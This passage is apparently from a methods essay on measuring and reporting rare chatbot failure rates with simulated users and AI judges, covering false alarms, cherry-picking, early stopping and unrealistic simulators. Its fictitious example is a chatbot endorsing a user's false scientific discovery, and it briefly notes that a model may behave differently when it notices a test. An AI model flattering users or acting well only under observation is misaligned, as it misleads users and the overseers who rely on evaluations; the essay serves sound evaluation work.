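where *q̂* is the observed share of flagged runs. Here it gives (1.445% − 1%)/0.89, or 0.5%. On average the correction works, but near zero it subtracts two numbers of similar size, and small errors in either can swamp the result. With 200 runs, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.95 percentage points, nearly twice the rate itself, and 45% of tests would give an estimate of zero or less. A typical error of 25% takes about 11,500 runs with this judge, compared with 3,200 for a judge that makes no mistakes.

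The developer also needs to know *f*, which it can only estimate. If the judge flags 2 of 200 conversations that people have found to be good, the exact interval for *f* is 0.1% to 3.6%. The corrected failure rate would be about 1.5% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end. Estimating a false-positive rate of 1% to within about 0.1 percentage points takes nearly 10,000 such conversations.

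When failures are rare, it is better to read every flagged run and discard the false alarms. Dividing the number of confirmed failures by *s* then corrects for those the judge missed. If all 4 of the developer's flagged runs are real failures and *s* is 90%, the estimated failure rate is 4/(200 × 0.9), or 2.2%.

Suppose the developer checks for missed failures by reading 50 of the 196 other runs, chosen at random, and finds none. With 95% confidence, there could still be up to 9 failures among the 196, more than twice as many as the judge found. At 15,000 words per conversation, the developer would have read 750,000 words. The search is easier if the judge gives scores, because the developer can read all the runs with middling scores and only a sample of those with low ones. In Bloom, the judge agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale.

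General measures of a judge's quality don't provide *s* and *f*. Gupta and colleagues compared their judge with people on 40 transcripts and found a rank correlation of 0.86, so the judge puts transcripts in roughly the right order. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, which leaves too few per behaviour to estimate how often the judge wrongly gives a 7. In ImpactBench, the majority of expert reviewers agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. If the judge were right 83.3% of the time on good and bad runs alike, the measured failure rate would be 18% when the true rate was 2%.

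When Gupta and colleagues had several models score the same transcripts five times, Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed its score, while GPT-5 often did. Consistent scores aren't necessarily correct, though, because a judge can make the same mistake every time.

False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If a new version of the chatbot halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the rate measured by a judge with the error rates above falls from 2.8% to 1.9%, or by about a third. A judge that checks every reply has more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags one reply in 1,000, independently each time, it flags about 5% of good 50-turn conversations.

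### Picking out the worst scenario or the best batch

Some results look alarming only because the tester had many to choose from. Suppose a developer runs 100 scenarios ten times each, and every scenario has a failure rate of exactly 2%. The chance that a given scenario fails at least twice is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 1.6%.

The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%. The developer would then have a persona with an apparent failure rate of 20%. The exact interval for 2 failures in 10 runs is 2.5% to 56%, which excludes the true rate. The interval is correct for a scenario picked in advance, but the developer picked this one because it had failed.

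With the usual correction for multiple comparisons, one scenario among 100 would need 4 failures in 10 runs to stand out from an overall failure rate of 2%. Running the scenario again is still a better check. If its failure rate is also 2%, 20 new runs have a 67% chance of containing no failures. The report should list the new runs separately from the original ones and state how many scenarios the developer had looked at.

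Selection can also make a chatbot look safer. If the true rate is 2% and the developer runs five batches of 200 conversations, there is a 37% chance that at least one batch has at most one failure. If the developer published only that batch, the reported rate would be 0.5% or less. Choosing the failure definition, the score threshold or the turn limit after seeing the results has the same effect, even if the developer does it in good faith.

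Dropping runs is a less obvious kind of selection. Anthropic found that filtering out Bloom runs that were unrealistic, or in which the target model seemed to notice the test, raised the elicitation rate and improved the quality of the test. There are good reasons to filter this way, but it changes the set of runs that the rate describes. If a model behaves well only when it notices the test, it would look worse after filtering. The report should give the counts before and after filtering.

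### Stopping at the first failure

Testers naturally stop when they have found what they were looking for. If a developer runs the surveyor's scenario until the first failure, at run *N*, and reports a rate of 1/*N*, the estimate is too high on average:

average of 1/*N* = −*p* · ln(*p*)/(1 − *p*).

For a true rate of 2%, this average is 8%, four times too high, because early failures give very high estimates. A failure in the first run, which happens one time in 50, gives an estimate of 100%.

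The bias shrinks if the developer waits for more failures. If a test stops at failure number *r*, on run *N*, an unbiased estimate of the failure rate is (*r* − 1)/(*N* − 1). A developer that planned to stop at the fourth failure and reached it on run 200 should report 3/199, or 1.5%, rather than 4/200, or 2%. The stopping rule affects the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval less than the estimate. Even when a test always stops at the first failure, the interval still covers the true rate at least 95% of the time.

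That guarantee no longer holds if the developer changes the plan after seeing results. Suppose it plans for 299 clean runs to test for a tolerance of 1%, sees one failure, and switches to the plan that allows one failure in 473 runs. Either plan alone would pass a chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% about 5% of the time, but switching between them this way raises that to 7.6%.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs beforehand and complete them all. If early stopping could save a lot of money, the developer can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid however often it looks at the results. One version compares the probability of the results under a candidate rate *p* with their average probability over all rates from 0 to 1. After *x* failures in *n* runs, the ratio is

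R(*p*) = ∫ θ*ˣ*(1 − θ)*ⁿ*⁻*ˣ* dθ / ( *pˣ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻*ˣ* ).

If *p* is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1 and has an expected value of 1 at every later point. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20. The interval therefore contains all rates for which the ratio is still below 20.

This freedom makes the interval wider. For 4 failures in 200 runs, the sequence gives 0.15% to 7.9%, while the exact interval for a fixed number of runs is 0.5% to 5.0%. A version that gives more weight to low rates would be narrower for rare failures, but the developer has to choose the weights before the runs start.

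### Simulated users who are too easy, or too determined

Even with a perfect judge and a fixed plan, the developer may measure the wrong thing because its simulated surveyors don't behave like real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones, using 1,000 real conversations in which people worked on a task with a chatbot for at least four turns. The researchers summarised each task and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the chatbot.

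The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators built from ordinary chatbot models with a persona wrote between 309 and 2,102. They also revealed more about themselves, expressed joy more often and gave much more positive feedback. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users cause less friction, so tests that use them may make the chatbot look better than it is. The seventh simulator, UserLM, was trained on real users' messages and wrote only 90 words. Part of its training data came from the same collection as the test conversations, which may have helped it.

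*Flipping the Dialogue*, the paper that introduced UserLM, also measured how much the choice of simulator affects the result. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM was closer to real people in several ways, such as the variety of its opening messages. But a simulator that explained the tasks badly would also lower the score, so the drop alone doesn't prove that 57.4% is closer to what real users would experience.

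Both studies suggest that simulated users make chatbots look too good, but they concern users who want a task done. In a safety test, simulated users can make a chatbot look too bad. ImpactBench instructs its simulated users to persist and to change tactics when the target deflects them, and internal experts rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they reviewed. Few real surveyors would argue as hard. The report should therefore leave open whether the developer's 2% is too high or too low for real customers.

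A simulator can also be realistic with one chatbot and misleading with another. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that developers train on old conversations with labels such as "ended up frustrated". Someone adds the label after reading the whole conversation, so it partly describes how the old chatbot behaved. In the paper's example, a shop assistant recommends each of two items equally often. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time when it is recommended and the worse one 20% of the time, so half of the conversations end in a purchase. A simulator that reproduces that share still predicts a 50% purchase rate for a new assistant that always recommends the better item, although the true rate is 80%.

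Their main theorem concerns the ratio between the true probability of the user's messages and their probability under such a simulator. If the ratio for a single message has a variance of at least η at every turn, then after *T* turns

variance of the ratio ≥ (1 + η)*ᵀ* − 1.

A developer could try to correct the failure rate by weighting each run with this ratio. If η is 0.05, 200 weighted runs are equivalent to at most about 149 unweighted runs after six turns, and at most about 17 after fifty.

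Here the variance of the correction explodes. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe this as an explosion in the variance of the test's results, which can mislead, because the raw share of failed runs has the same variance as always and would come with an ordinary-looking interval. The condition on η is also stronger than they suggest. They argue that any change of chatbot guarantees it, but once a conversation has settled what the label will be, the next message adds no information about the label and its ratio is 1.

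The theorem doesn't apply to a simulated user whose traits the developer fixes before the conversation, which is one of the proposed remedies. But a prompt can cause a similar problem without any training. If the developer instructs the surveyor to become convinced, he will do so even when the target model shows him why he is wrong, and a better model will look hardly better than a worse one. The developer could instead write that the surveyor is proud of his idea, enjoys praise and drops a claim when a measurement contradicts it. His belief can then grow or fade depending on the replies he gets.

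### A model report

The table shows how the developer could report its test. As before, the details are fictitious. In this version, the simulated users couldn't leave early, and each of the 4 failures came from a different scenario.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 4 failures in 200 runs (2.0%) |
| 95% interval | 0.5% to 7.4% for similar scenarios (Wilson, effective sample size of 91, assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.3); 0.8% to 5.0% if all runs were independent |
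| Failure | The target model tells the user, as its own assessment, that the discovery is real, or advises the user to act as if it were; definition fixed before the first run |
| Scenarios and repeats | 40 scenarios by the developer's own staff, 5 runs each |
| Turn limit | 50 turns; 196 runs reached it without a failure |
| Failures by turn | First failures at turns 9, 22, 31 and 44 |
| Failures by scenario | 1 of 5 runs in each of four scenarios, 0 of 5 in the other 36 |
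| Judge checks | Two people read the 4 flagged runs and confirmed all of them; they read 50 of the other 196 at random and found no failure, which leaves up to 9 missed failures possible |
| Stopping and exclusions | 200 runs planned and completed; no earlier batches; 3 runs broke off because of server errors, and the developer replaced them before any judging |
| Simulated user | Traits fixed in advance, belief free to change; no comparison with real customers yet |
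| Settings and versions | Exact versions of all three models, their prompts and temperatures, the dates of the runs, and seeds 1 to 200, one per run |
| Records | All 200 transcripts and verdicts, including the replaced runs |

The wider interval comes first because 4 failures are too few to show that the scenarios are alike. That interval doesn't account for failures the judge may have missed, which would raise the rate, so the report lists them on a separate line. If all 4 failures had come from the surveyor, the result line should include that. If no run had failed, the line would read "0 failures in 200 runs" and would still need an upper limit.

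The developer may still want to publish the surveyor's transcript, since a table can't show how a friendly conversation leads to advice to write to a physics journal. The caption should then give the numbers: "This is one of 4 failures in 200 runs. The scenario failed in 1 of 5 runs, at turn 31. We chose this transcript because it is the easiest to follow."
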